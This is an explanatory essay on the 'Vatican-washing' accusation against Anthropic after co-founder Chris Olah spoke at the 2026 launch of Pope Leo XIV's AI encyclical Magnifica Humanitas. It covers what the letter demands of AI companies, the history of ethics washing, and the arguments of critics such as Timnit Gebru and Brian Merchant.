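# The "Vatican-washing" charge against Anthropic over its appearance with Pope Leo XIV

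## What happened at the Vatican on 25 May 2026

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), at the Vatican. The encyclical, a formal papal teaching letter, is about protecting the human person in the age of artificial intelligence. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, sat on the panel with the pope and gave one of the speeches. Leo thanked him "in a special way" and a few minutes later said that AI had to be "disarmed" because it was at risk of becoming "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". The pope's full address is in the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

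Catholics and people in the technology industry began arguing about Olah's place on the panel before the event. They wanted to know why an AI executive should sit with the pope while the pope warned about AI. One answer was "Vatican-washing", the charge that a company uses association with the Catholic Church to seem more ethical than its conduct warrants. It is a form of "ethics washing", in which a company uses talk or gestures about ethics in place of real constraints on what it does. The Guardian published an article on Vatican-washing on 30 May and quoted a LinkedIn post by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who had made the accusation against Anthropic. Three days before the launch, Religion News Service had reported in *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026) that some people were already wondering about "pope washing".

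### Anthropic, Olah and Leo XIV

Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought that OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models, and is one of the few "frontier labs", the companies that build the most capable systems. It presents itself as more alert to the dangers of AI than its competitors, and it has asked religious leaders, Catholics among them, for advice on how to make AI behave ethically, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026). At the time of the launch the company was also suing the Trump administration. The administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to give the US military unrestricted use of it, as Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026)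 recount in *Pope Leo called AI an ‘instrument of domination, exclusion and death.’*

Olah was 33 when he spoke at the Vatican. He leads Anthropic's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes his background in *Who is Chris Olah?*. Olah grew up in Toronto as a devout evangelical Christian and became an atheist at 15. He left the University of Toronto after about a year of mathematics, and in 2012 he won $100,000 from the Thiel Fellowship, which the investor Peter Thiel created for young people who want an alternative to a conventional degree. He spent three years from 2015 at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and led the interpretability team at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020. He left OpenAI with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and the company's other future founders because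 of concerns about safety. By early June 2026 the Bloomberg Billionaires Index put his fortune at just under $8 billion.

Leo XIV became pope in May 2025 and is the first pope born in the United States. He has a mathematics degree from Villanova University, belongs to the Augustinian order and spent years as a missionary in Peru. AI has been one of his themes from the start. Winfield and colleagues write that within days of his election he declared it the biggest challenge facing humanity.

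### The encyclical and its date

The document's rank matters to the dispute because it is part of what made a seat at the launch valuable. Adibuah (2026), in *EWTN News explains*, places encyclicals in the pope's "ordinary magisterium", his everyday teaching authority. A pope does not normally use one to speak *ex cathedra*, which means making a rare and solemn declaration on faith or morals, such as the one that defined the dogma of the Assumption in 1950. An encyclical still counts for much more than a pope's personal opinion. Canon law requires Catholics to give such letters "a religious submission of the intellect and will", which Adibuah takes to mean that they should presume the pope is teaching the truth and sincerely respect what he teaches.

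Recent popes have written few encyclicals. Francis wrote four and Benedict XVI three, though John Paul II wrote 14 and Leo XIII, in the nineteenth century, wrote 88. Observers therefore read a pope's first encyclical closely for his priorities. Popes once wrote encyclicals only for bishops, but since John XXIII's *Pacem in Terris* of 1963 they have increasingly addressed "all men of goodwill", Catholic or not. Olah, an atheist, used nearly the same phrase when he asked "all people of good will" to follow the pope's example.

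Leo signed the letter on 15 May 2026, ten days before he released it. The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* ("Of New Things"), the 1891 encyclical in which Leo XIII addressed the condition of industrial workers. Leo XIII defended workers' rights and the right to private property, warned against socialism, and set out what states and employers owed workers. Modern Catholic social teaching, the Church's body of thought on work, property and the common good, began with that text.

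Leo XIV had already drawn the parallel on 10 May 2025, when he told the College of Cardinals that the Church was offering its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI. At the launch he said that the present transformation was of similar magnitude, "with perhaps even greater consequences". If the parallel holds, the companies that build AI are in roughly the same position as the industrial employers of 1891, and one of those companies, Anthropic, had a speaker on the platform.

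### The launch

The Holy See Press Office (2026) announced the event on 18 May, giving the time, the hall and the list of speakers. The announcement was unusual in two ways.

Pope Leo XIV presented the encyclical himself, which no pope had done before, according to the National Catholic Reporter (2026). Vatican officials and invited experts usually present major documents in the press office, and the pope does not attend, as Colsy (2026) explains in *Vatican to present Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical on May 25*. Leo moved the presentation to the Synod Hall, sat on the panel and gave an address.

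The other was Olah. Before the release, a senior Vatican source familiar with the planning told the same newspaper, "We haven't usually invited someone from the outside", and called the gesture an expression of the Vatican's desire to take a fuller part in discussions already under way. Laypeople had sat on a comparable panel in 2015, when the Vatican released *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment, but Olah had co-founded a leading company in the industry that the pope was criticising. Both sides agree that the Vatican invited him. Leo thanked Olah "for accepting our invitation". Anthropic published the speech that day in Olah (2026), *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, and the introduction also describes him as an invited speaker. Anthropic added that he took part under its initiative "to widen the conversation"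 about AI.

The Synod Hall holds about 380 people. Officials of the Roman Curia (the Vatican's administration), diplomats and academics took up most of the seats, with Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago in the front row and the US ambassador to the Holy See, Brian Burch, also present. Before he sat down, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar whom the Vatican often consults on AI, went over to shake Olah's hand and gave him a thumbs-up. The Vatican also streamed the event online. In the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026), an account by one of the Vatican departments involved, the speakers came in this order:

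- Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's Secretary of State, moderated. He opened by describing a Church that wants to listen to those "directly involved in this transformation", and he spoke again after the other panellists had finished.
- Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the department for doctrine, took the passages that he called "the most theological", in which Leo treats human limits as part of what a person is and not as defects to remove.
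- Anna Rowlands, a political theologian at Durham University in England, went through the main themes and set them within the tradition of Catholic social teaching.
- Christopher Olah spoke about the pressures that can pull AI companies away from doing the right thing, and asked for critics from outside the industry.
- Leocadie Lushombo, a theologian at the Jesuit School of Theology of Santa Clara University in California, spoke about the most vulnerable communities, the protection of workers and the effects of AI on conscience.
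- Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the department for human development, compared the future of AI to a building site and said that its direction depends on human choices.
- Leo XIV spoke last and gave his blessing.

The pope spoke in English for about ten minutes. He said he had listened to engineers, politicians, parents and teachers while preparing the letter, and had also heard "very troubling" accounts of autonomous weapons and of algorithms that shut people out of healthcare and jobs. In his demand to "disarm" AI, he compared it to nuclear weapons, which the Church has campaigned against for decades. He admitted that "disarm" was a strong word and said he had chosen it deliberately. He then turned to building and recalled the 2017 floods in northern Peru, from which he learned that rebuilding also means repairing the bonds between people. He also told the audience not to fear AI.

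Leo's words to Olah drew the most attention. In the name of the Church, he accepted Olah's invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak", and he called it a sign of hope that the two sides could listen to each other "with our differences", which he did not specify. *Inside the Launch of 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (National Catholic Register, 2026) reports that some listeners heard "work together" instead of "walk together", and that a joke spread on social media that the pope was joining Anthropic as an "angel investor". The Register's correspondent considered the thanks to Olah the most remarkable part of the pope's remarks. He explained that "walk together" belongs to the vocabulary of "synodality", the consultative style of Church government that Pope Francis favoured and that Leo has promised to continue.

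Few people in the hall had read the document. The Vatican had guarded it closely to avoid a repeat of 2015, when a journalist put a leaked copy of *Laudato Si'* online three days early. In two decades of covering the Vatican, the National Catholic Register's correspondent could remember no text guarded as closely. Many bishops received only short summaries, and reporters had five and a half hours to read more than 42,000 words and write about them. A photograph of the pope greeting a technology billionaire was easier to take in than the text, and The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that the unveiling had "overshadowed the document itself in some ways".

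### From the launch to the June debate

Olah's appearance, the first criticisms and the Guardian article all came in the last two weeks of May. The argument continued through June, by which time Anthropic had made two large financial announcements.

On Thursday 28 May, three days after the launch, Anthropic (2026) said that it had raised $65 billion from investors at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. Large cloud-computing companies had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion, including $5 billion from Amazon. Anthropic also disclosed that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. Investors had valued the company at $380 billion in February, so its valuation had grown to about two and a half times that figure in three months. Quartz (2026) reported that the round made Anthropic the most valuable AI start-up in the world. It overtook OpenAI, which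 was valued at $852 billion and had still ranked ahead of Anthropic on the day of the launch.

The Guardian article followed on Saturday 30 May. On Monday 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company must register with the SEC before it can sell shares to the public, and a confidential draft lets the SEC begin its review before investors see the contents. Anthropic had not yet set the number of shares or their price, and said the filing gave it "the option to go public".

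Fortune published its profile of Olah on 3 June. On 5 June, Catholic World Report's *Anthropic urges ‘pause’ or ‘slowdown’ of AI development after Leo’s encyclical* (2026) linked the company's concern that humans could lose control of AI to the pope's own warnings. On 12 June, Rowlands, who had shared the platform with Olah, discussed the encyclical's reception on the America Magazine podcast *Anna Rowlands on the ‘Magnifica Humanitas’ debates* (2026). By then, people were raising questions that went well beyond Anthropic, including whether workers could cite the encyclical to claim a religious exemption from using AI in their jobs.

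On 5 October, The Catholic Herald reported in *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) that Olah had considered withdrawing Anthropic from the event after reading the pope's position on AI. If the report is right, Olah went into the launch knowing more about the pope's view of his industry than most of the audience did.

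## What the pope's letter says about AI and the companies that build it

Much of *Magnifica Humanitas* is about subjects other than AI. The first two chapters cover the history and principles of Catholic social teaching, and Leo reaches AI only at paragraph 97, in the third. The fourth chapter covers truth, schooling and work, and the fifth covers war. His expectations of AI companies are therefore scattered across the letter, and some appear in passages on much older subjects, such as property and slavery.

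Leo appears to name no AI company in the letter. The newsletter writer thezvi summarised it paragraph by paragraph in *RTMH*, and that summary mentions none. Leo writes about the industry as a whole, so his criticisms apply to Anthropic and its competitors alike.

### Private power, law and oversight

Leo relies heavily on subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that decisions should be made as close as possible to the people they affect. Catholics have often used it against an overbearing state, but Leo applies it to technology companies (paragraphs 68–72), which he says "exercise de facto power over the conditions of everyday life". *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, a largely hostile review in the conservative religious magazine *First Things*, calls this a shrewd observation.

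Leo also extends the Church's old doctrine on property, which holds that the earth's resources exist for the benefit of all and that owners may keep private property as long as it serves the common good. In paragraph 67 he adds patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data to those resources. By this reasoning, a company may own an AI model but may not run it for its owners' benefit alone.

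In the third chapter, Leo demands that someone answer for an AI system at every stage and that people be able to challenge its decisions (105). He says governments need robust legal frameworks and independent oversight, and he defends slowing the spread of AI as "an exercise of responsible care for the human family" (106). He also wants AI monopolies exposed and made to serve the common good (109). He does not say what the laws should contain or who should provide the oversight. ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* (2026), a guide to the letter by a Catholic analyst at a technology newsletter, attributes this to the principle of subsidiarity, under which Leo leaves the specifics to governments, companies and local communities.

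Paragraph 107 is about "alignment", the AI field's word for making a system act on the values people want it to have. Leo objects to leaving this to the companies, not to the aim itself. He writes that making AI more moral is "not enough if that morality is determined by a few", and he asks for "the possibility of openly discussing the ethical frameworks involved". Without that discussion, he warns, whoever controls AI will build their own moral outlook into it as an "invisible infrastructure".

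Leo is asking who chose an AI model's values. This is the letter's most awkward point for a company with a reputation for ethics, because a lab could give its model admirable values and still fall short by Leo's standard. Tim Hwang of the Institute for Christian Machine Intelligence made a similar point on ChinaTalk's podcast. He said companies have wanted to treat AI safety as neutral and objective, and that the unintended result is "an aristocracy of AI alignment".

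Leo's remedy is political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities can still take part and ask questions. thezvi thinks this looks like a recipe for obstruction by interest groups. The wording is loose enough that a company could read it as a call for consultation and a critic could read it as a call to give the public a veto.

### What Leo means by "disarm"

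Leo wanted the word to startle people. He said at the launch that the moment needed words capable of "attracting attention, awakening consciences" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Pope Leo reminds us of the value of our shared humanity*, 2026). The letter also defines the word in paragraph 110.

For Leo, disarming AI means freeing it from "the mentality of 'armed' competition", which he finds in business as well as in armies. He describes this competition as a race for "ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets" in pursuit of geopolitical or commercial dominance. Disarming AI also means discrediting the idea that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern", taking technology out of monopolistic control, and opening it to debate. He adds that to disarm "does not mean rejecting technology, but preventing it from dominating humanity".

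A company that had never sold anything to an army could therefore be "armed" in Leo's sense if it was racing its rivals to build larger models. *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026), a Religion News Service article published by Michigan Public, lists stricter state and international regulation as part of disarmament. Leo does want such regulation, but he also writes that "merely regulating it is insufficient", so obeying the law would not be enough to disarm a company.

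AI companies and governments often argue that they must move fast because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. The letter does not answer this argument directly. ChinaTalk's analyst expected it to, and was surprised to find only one paragraph on the arms race, which names neither the United States nor China. He suggests that the Church wants to avoid taking sides and cares more about acting rightly than about who wins.

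### Work, hidden labour and energy

In the fourth chapter Leo describes work as "a requirement of the human condition", through which people mature, support their families and contribute to something larger than themselves. Money from the state may be necessary in an emergency, he writes, but it "cannot become the sole response". He therefore disagrees with those who expect AI to do most of the work while people live on a universal basic income. ChinaTalk's analyst sees a further reason for his position in *Rerum Novarum*, where Leo XIII wrote that capital and labour need each other. Workers lose their bargaining power if owners no longer need them.

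Leo welcomes machines that take over menial tasks and accepts that society cannot preserve every existing job, but he condemns putting profit ahead of people. He asks companies to protect and create jobs now, before the losses come, and asks governments to use taxation, social protection and industrial policy against inequality. He does not say how many jobs a company may eliminate or how quickly, and he admits that the problems of labour have no easy solutions.

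The same chapter also discusses the people whose work AI depends on. Data workers, often in bad conditions, label, write or filter the material companies use to train AI models. First Things mentions the letter's concern about poor wages for data labellers in Africa, and ChinaTalk includes child labour in rare earth mining among the abuses that worry the Church. Leo then discusses "new forms of slavery". He condemns all slavery, trafficking and treatment of people as commodities, and apologises for the Church's slowness to condemn slavery in the past. He also denounces a "colonialism" that takes data from people and regions as earlier colonisers took bodies and land.

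Leo discusses low-paid data work next to slavery, but he does not seem to call every badly paid labelling contract slavery. A company with underpaid contractors has not committed the gravest wrong in the chapter, but his criticism still applies to it. Near the end of the letter, he asks Christians to look into supply chains for themselves.

Energy and water get much less space. In paragraph 101 Leo lists AI's growing carbon emissions and its growing use of energy, water and natural resources among its risks. He calls the task "ecological in the deepest sense" in paragraph 110, but there he mainly means AI as an environment in which people now live. He sets no limit on consumption and no standard for data centres. ChinaTalk's analyst reasonably derives one from subsidiarity, suggesting that companies should consult communities about where and how they build data centres and what residents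 get in return.

### Weapons and responsibility in war

Leo makes his most specific demands in the fifth chapter. He writes that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems", because moral judgement is more than calculation. He says a particular human being must be responsible for every potentially lethal decision, with an "identifiable and verifiable" chain of responsibility. Military systems should keep enough of a record for others to reconstruct how a decision was made. He also says "speed and efficiency" should never be the main motive for irreversible acts in war. He calls for international agreements to restrain the technological arms race, and tells researchers to take responsibility for the moral implications of their work.

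These rules would exclude a fully autonomous weapon. They would not obviously exclude an AI system that sorts intelligence reports or suggests targets to an officer who then decides, although Leo's demand for "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" would rule out approving each suggestion without thinking. He leaves open whether an AI company may work for an army. His conditions imply that he expects armies to use AI, but he also blames the military-industrial complex for fuelling war. Whether a defence contract is consistent with the letter would depend on what the contract allowed.

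### Paragraph 99

Leo leads into his best-known paragraph by warning, in paragraph 98, that any statement about AI may soon be out of date and that even the designers of these systems have "only a limited understanding of their actual functioning". He calls the systems more "cultivated" than "built".

The pope is far less cautious in paragraph 99. He writes that AI systems imitate certain functions of human intelligence and often surpass people in speed, but "do not undergo experiences" and "do not feel joy or pain". He says they have no body, do not mature through relationships, and have no moral conscience, since they do not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences. He describes what engineers call learning as "a form of statistical adaptation", without inner growth.

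This claim supports much of the rest of the letter. If a machine cannot bear responsibility, a person has to, whether the decision concerns a loan or an air strike. But Leo offers little argument for the claim, and thezvi complains that he asserts contested claims as settled ones. Olah described the models rather differently at the launch. John-Clark Levin of Kurzweil Technologies, another guest on the ChinaTalk podcast, said that Leo uses words such as "understand" almost as theological terms, with beliefs about the soul built into them. Levin thought Leo was correct about today's models in that narrow sense, but worried that ordinary readers would conclude that an AI without understanding could not do anything dangerous.

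Paragraph 100 comes close to giving companies an instruction, which paragraph 99 does not do. Leo grants that a machine's imitation of advice, friendship or love can be "engaging and at times genuinely helpful", but warns that it can also create the "illusion of a relationship" and mislead "less discerning users". First Things considers the concession seriously harmful, given how many people have come to depend on flattering chatbots. Even with the concession, a company would be going against the letter if it encouraged its users to mistake the illusion for a real relationship.

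### Weak, or close to a ban?

Readers disagreed about how forceful the letter is. Matthew Walther, in the New York Times, called it "disappointingly measured and cautious" (quoted in Newser's *Op-Ed*, 2026). Compact's *What Pope Leo Should Have Said About AI* accuses Leo of accepting technological development as the natural course of events and of avoiding specifics. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) makes the most concrete complaint, that retraining can help with small-scale unemployment but would not cope with job losses on the scale AI companies hope to achieve.

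Others thought Leo had gone very far. Cusack (2026), in *Reactions to Magnifica Humanitas reveal anxieties of the AI age*, describes near-apocalyptic coverage in Forbes. The investor David Sacks warned of "handing governments sweeping power". ChinaTalk reports that some people on social media called the letter a "fatwa against AI" or a crusade.

The letter does not support the idea of a ban on AI. Leo says that disarming AI is not rejecting it, and in paragraph 99 he credits AI with "tangible benefits across many fields". The best argument on the other side is thezvi's reading of paragraph 105. Nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches a decision, so a rule against opaque decisions would in practice prohibit all AI decisions. Leo's own admission in paragraph 98 makes this harder to dismiss. But paragraph 105 follows a discussion of decisions about people's rights, opportunities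 and freedom (102–103). Even on a strict reading, it would stop AI from settling such matters by itself, and a company could still sell a model that drafts letters or writes code.

Those who call the letter weak have a better case, but only on some points. Leo proposes no tax rate, regulator or deadline. Levin noted that he does not mention artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) or the risk of human extinction, both of which the Vatican had at least touched on sixteen months earlier in its note *Antiqua et Nova*. But Leo also flatly rules out letting machines make lethal decisions and tells the industry that regulation will not be enough, and neither position is mild. ChinaTalk's verdict, "neither weak tea nor jihad", fits the text. Leo is firm about principles but says little about how to carry them out, which also makes it easy for a company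 to claim to agree with many of them.

The pope's teachings imply these tests for a company like Anthropic, though he did not write a checklist for companies. "Prohibition" means he condemns something outright, "demand" means he asks for something, and "judgement" means he raises a concern but gives no clear standard.

| Test for the company | Where in the letter | Force |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts binding law and independent oversight, and people can challenge its systems' decisions. | 105–106 | Demand |
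| People outside the company have a real part in choosing its AI's values. | 107 | Demand |
| It does not race for dominance, seek a monopoly or treat technical power as a right to govern. | 109–110 | Demand |
| It protects and creates jobs before AI removes them, and does not rely on cash payments as the whole answer. | Chapter 4 | Demand |
| No one in its supply chain works in slavery or is treated as a commodity. | Chapter 4 | Prohibition |
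| It treats data workers fairly and does not exploit the people and regions that supply its data. | Chapter 4 | Demand |
| It takes responsibility for its use of energy, water and other resources. | 101 | Judgement |
| Its AI makes no lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions. | Chapter 5 | Prohibition |
| In military use, an identifiable person answers for each lethal decision, and others can reconstruct how it came about. | Chapter 5 | Demand |
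| It does not lead users to believe that its AI has feelings, a conscience or real friendship to offer. | 99–100 | Judgement |

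## The critics' case against the appearance

To accuse a company of Vatican-washing is to say that it uses somebody else's good name to hide its failures, or at least benefits when people overlook them. A company could fail most of the tests in the pope's letter without being guilty of this. Critics took the idea from an older argument about technology companies and ethics.

### From greenwashing to ethics washing

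"Greenwashing" means advertising a concern for the environment that a company's operations do not bear out. *When There’s no Fun in Funding*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, discusses a later variant, "ethics-washing", which it lists beside "green-washing" and "art-washing" and describes as commercial actors co-opting ethicists or other researchers who make ethical claims. Anthropic's critics allege something close to this, with a pope in place of the ethicist.

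The complaint about technology companies goes back at least to 2018, when Wagner wrote in *Ethics as an escape* that governments unable or unwilling to regulate were treating ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option, and that ethics had become the new form of industry self-regulation. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger brought the charge to a wider public in April 2019. He had spent nine months in a group of 52 experts writing AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission, and when the Commission presented them, he attacked them in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. He wrote that the talk of "trustworthy AI" served to open up new markets, and that the debates about ethics were "elegant public decorations" for a large-scale investment plan. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints the passage.

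Metzinger had seen this happen as a member of the group. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reconstructs the group's work from interviews with its members. Industry had 26 of the 52 experts, 23 from companies and three from lobbying associations, while only four experts specialized in ethics. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the retailer Zalando, were assigned to draw up "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members then pushed to delete the term. The published guidelines contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and instead describe "tensions" that developers should weigh and document.

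The guidelines were not binding. The group was also supposed to advise on legislation, but in November 2018 it had suspended that discussion because it feared that the guidelines would be late. Work on ethics therefore displaced work on law, which is the core of Metzinger's definition. As Klöver and Fanta report it, companies practise ethics washing when they join an ethical debate to postpone or prevent legal regulation. Metzinger told university leaders in Paris that technology firms were funding academic research for the same purpose, according to Times Higher Education.

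Metzinger still saw value in the guidelines, calling them a compromise he was not proud of but also the best document in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, took the same mixed view. He had worked with Metzinger on passages that were left out of the final text, and he agreed that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time". The European Union adopted a binding AI Act in 2024, so any delay the industry gained was temporary.

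Other writers were less careful to keep the two judgements apart, and Bietti (2020) objected in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*. She accepted that ethics washing was on the rise and that companies were using the word "ethics" to support deregulation. But she thought the backlash had led to "ethics bashing", the error of reducing moral philosophy to companies' ethics boards and voluntary codes. People who make this error see ethics as a façade or ivory-tower talk, or assume that it competes with political organising. Bietti sees ethics as a method of inquiry that people can use to question the companies' own schemes.

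Someone who dismissed the encyclical because Olah sat on the panel would be making this mistake. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), a blog post from August, makes it too when it calls it "naïve, and in fact ridiculous" to suppose that "techno-capitalists have a legitimate interest in ethics". For anyone who starts from that view, no evidence about Anthropic's conduct could count in the company's favour.

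*AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* (van Maanen, 2022) offers a good reply to Bietti. Van Maanen agrees that a company's use of ethics is different from ethics itself, but suspects that the field's own work has made ethics easy for companies to use. Scholars and companies produce lists of general principles that are simple to publish and hard to enforce, and the lists become "paper tigers". He holds those who write them partly responsible for what companies then do with them. The same could happen to *Magnifica Humanitas*, which is also short on practical detail. By van Maanen's reasoning, the Vatican would share the blame for any misuse of the launch, however sound the letter is.

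### Four conditions

For the charge against Anthropic to hold, these things have to be true:

1. Some of the Church's credibility passes to the company, so that customers, investors, officials or the public think better of it.
2. The company's conduct falls short of what that credibility implies.
3. Scrutiny or regulation of the company becomes weaker as a result.
4. In the stronger version of the charge, the company intended this.

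The weaker version makes no claim about intention. Olah could have meant every word of his speech, and Anthropic could still have gained a reputation it had not earned and made officials less inclined to press it. Metzinger's definition is the stronger kind because it attributes a goal to the companies. James Steinhoff, of University College Dublin, describes something closer to the weaker version. He calls AI ethics a form of ethics washing, but he also argues that it gives large technology companies indirect control over research, a benefit they would have even if they fooled nobody.

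Outsiders will find it hard to establish Anthropic's intent. The Catholic Herald reported that Olah thought about withdrawing, which does not fit a simple plan to exploit the pope, although a company anxious about its image might also have hesitated.

A company's conduct is easier to check, but how good it has to be depends on what people thought a place on the panel meant. If it meant only that the speaker was worth hearing, a company with serious faults could honestly accept. Nearly all the critics assume that people took it as an endorsement of the company's character, in which case much smaller faults would matter.

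### Critics who fault the Vatican

Timnit Gebru is the best-known critic, and her complaint is at least as much about the Church as about Anthropic. She is a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the type of system Claude is. Awomosu's *Vatican Washing* summarizes her post, which used the words "Vatican washing, like greenwashing". Gebru wrote that the Vatican could have partnered with exploited data workers fighting for their rights, people whose water is polluted by data centres, or others harmed by AI. Instead, she argued, it endorsed Anthropic by featuring it.

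She was harsher on Bluesky. PulseAugur's *Timnit Gebru criticizes Anthropic's Vatican partnership*, a news aggregator page, reproduces several of her posts. In one, she listed practices the Church could have demanded an end to: the theft of data, "exploiting labor, killing the environment", misleading people with human-like designs and lying about what AI products can do. Instead, she wrote, the Vatican had partnered with the company, which was "like partnering with Sackler family to discuss harms of oxy". Members of the Sackler family owned Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin and which many Americans blame for helping to start the country's opioid epidemic. The family also gave heavily to museums, several of which later removed its name.

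The comparison is right that people who profit from a harm are poor guides to it, and that an institution that gives them a platform lends them some of its standing. But it assumes that Anthropic's conduct is comparable to Purdue's, which is in dispute, and "partnered" is a strong word for an invitation to give a speech. It also leaves out Pope Leo's letter, which condemns the exploitation of data workers, the taking of data from poorer regions and the "illusion of a relationship" with a machine. Leo did not tell Anthropic by name to stop anything, but the letter addresses several of Gebru's demands to the whole industry.

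Her point about who was invited is harder to answer. None of the seven speakers was a data worker or spoke as a neighbour of a data centre. Leocadie Lushombo talked about vulnerable communities and the protection of workers, but as a theologian. The Vatican wanted to hear from those "directly involved" in the transformation, in Cardinal Parolin's phrase, and a person paid to label training data is as directly involved as an executive. This objection is about whom the Church should listen to, so it requires none of the four conditions and would stand even if nobody thought better of Anthropic after the launch.

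Awomosu, who worked in advertising and then at companies including Facebook and Uber, extends it to credit. She admires the encyclical and thinks the pope is sincere. But she is angry that Gebru and other researchers had given similar warnings for years, with evidence, and that companies ignored them or pushed them out. One of them, Joy Buolamwini, had documented the failures of facial recognition on Black women. In Awomosu's words, "The Pope says it and suddenly it's groundbreaking," and an AI executive got a place on the platform before these researchers did.

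Émile Torres, a philosopher and frequent critic of the AI industry, also blamed the Pope and effective altruism (EA) in an article titled "Shame on the Pope, Shame on EA, Shame on Anthropic". EA is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and it has long funded and staffed research on the dangers of AI. On Bluesky, Gebru called it a religion that worships "so-called artificial general intelligence" and said it had now merged with "entrenched religious institutions". Audible's *Pope Leo's Anti-AI Encyclical*, a podcast episode on the letter's merits and faults, lists Torres's article as further reading. The episode notes call the launch a "co-presentation" with a company "branding itself as most concerned with 'AI Safety'".

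This criticism is hard to reconcile with the accusation of washing. A company that worships artificial general intelligence believes in what it is doing, even if mistakenly, and would be trying to convert the Vatican more than to use it as cover. The critics would then be objecting to Anthropic's sincere aims, which could support only the weaker version of the charge. The letter also gives little sign that Leo was converted, since he does not mention artificial general intelligence and denies that machines have experiences or a conscience.

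### Critics who fault Anthropic

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, published the fullest argument for the stronger version, *How Anthropic used AI ethics slop to play the pope and eclipse OpenAI*, on 29 May in his newsletter, Blood in the Machine. highplainsdem (2026) posted long extracts on a political forum the next day. Merchant treats the Vatican appearance as one episode in a campaign of several months. He describes "a carefully plotted and heavily narrativized ascent" based on the "mostly untrue" idea that Anthropic has stricter morals than its rivals. He writes that the company "cozied up to the pope, mugged for the cameras", and turned "months of ethical AI theater into an eye-watering payday", by which he means the $65 billion funding round of 28 May.

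To support the claim about conduct, Merchant lists pirated books, the rapid building of data centres, deals with the Trump administration and with Elon Musk's SpaceX, and an even harder push than OpenAI's to automate jobs. Because Anthropic is known for being better than its competitors, he only needs to show that it is about the same, and he writes that Anthropic shares each of OpenAI's structural, environmental and ethical problems.

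He offers less support for the claim that reputation led to investment. He first credits Anthropic's rise to a popular product, then adds luck and a good sense of the public mood. Any of these could have attracted investors without the pope's help, and a funding round of that size takes longer than three days to arrange. He infers the plotting from the order of events. His account would look much the same if Anthropic had always held its stated beliefs and found that they were also good for business.

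Two other writers concentrated on Olah's speech and the job he returned to afterwards. In *Anthropic Cofounder Travels to Vatican, Tells Pope They’re Finding “Unsettling” Things*, published on the technology site Futurism, Tangermann argues that Anthropic "appears to want it both ways" by building AI it describes as potentially dangerous while sending people to Rome to ask for more oversight. Olah told the audience that Anthropic works under incentives that can "sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". Tangermann thinks this makes the company sound like exactly the kind of entity Leo accuses of seeking "monopolistic control".

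That claim goes further than the quotation supports. Every commercial company has incentives that can conflict with doing right, and most are not monopolies. Tangermann also says the pope said AI should not be used in war, but the letter sets conditions on military use without ruling it out. The contradiction he points to exists, but Olah stated it himself from the platform. Such an admission can be honest, and it can also work as a defence, because a speaker who has already conceded a conflict of interest is harder to embarrass with it.

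The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots* praises the encyclical at length but criticizes Olah's participation in its launch, which seemed "a fundamentally hollow gesture" by a company wanting to polish its "lesser evil" brand. The column credits Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's demand to remove its safeguards, but argues that this sets the bar too low. It adds that at about the same time, Anthropic dropped a promise that had been central to its safety policy, to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. Amodei's reason was that a less scrupulous company might build such models first and leave the world less safe.

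The abandoned promise is the best evidence about conduct in any of these pieces. Anthropic had imposed the constraint on itself, and keeping it would have required some sacrifice. The company gave it up under the kind of competitive pressure that Olah described in Rome three months later. Leo calls such pressure "armed" competition and asks companies to get out of it. The columnist replies to Amodei that "if we don't build it, someone else will" is never a decent rationale.

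The columnist criticises the rest of Olah's speech line by line, with mixed results. The columnist calls his remark that AI may displace human labour on a very large scale "inevitability-speak minus accountability", and it is fair to say that he spoke of displacement as something that might happen, not as something his company was selling. But the columnist also treats his statement that AI systems are "grown" and not engineered like a bridge as absurd, though Leo makes nearly the same observation when he calls them more "cultivated" than "built".

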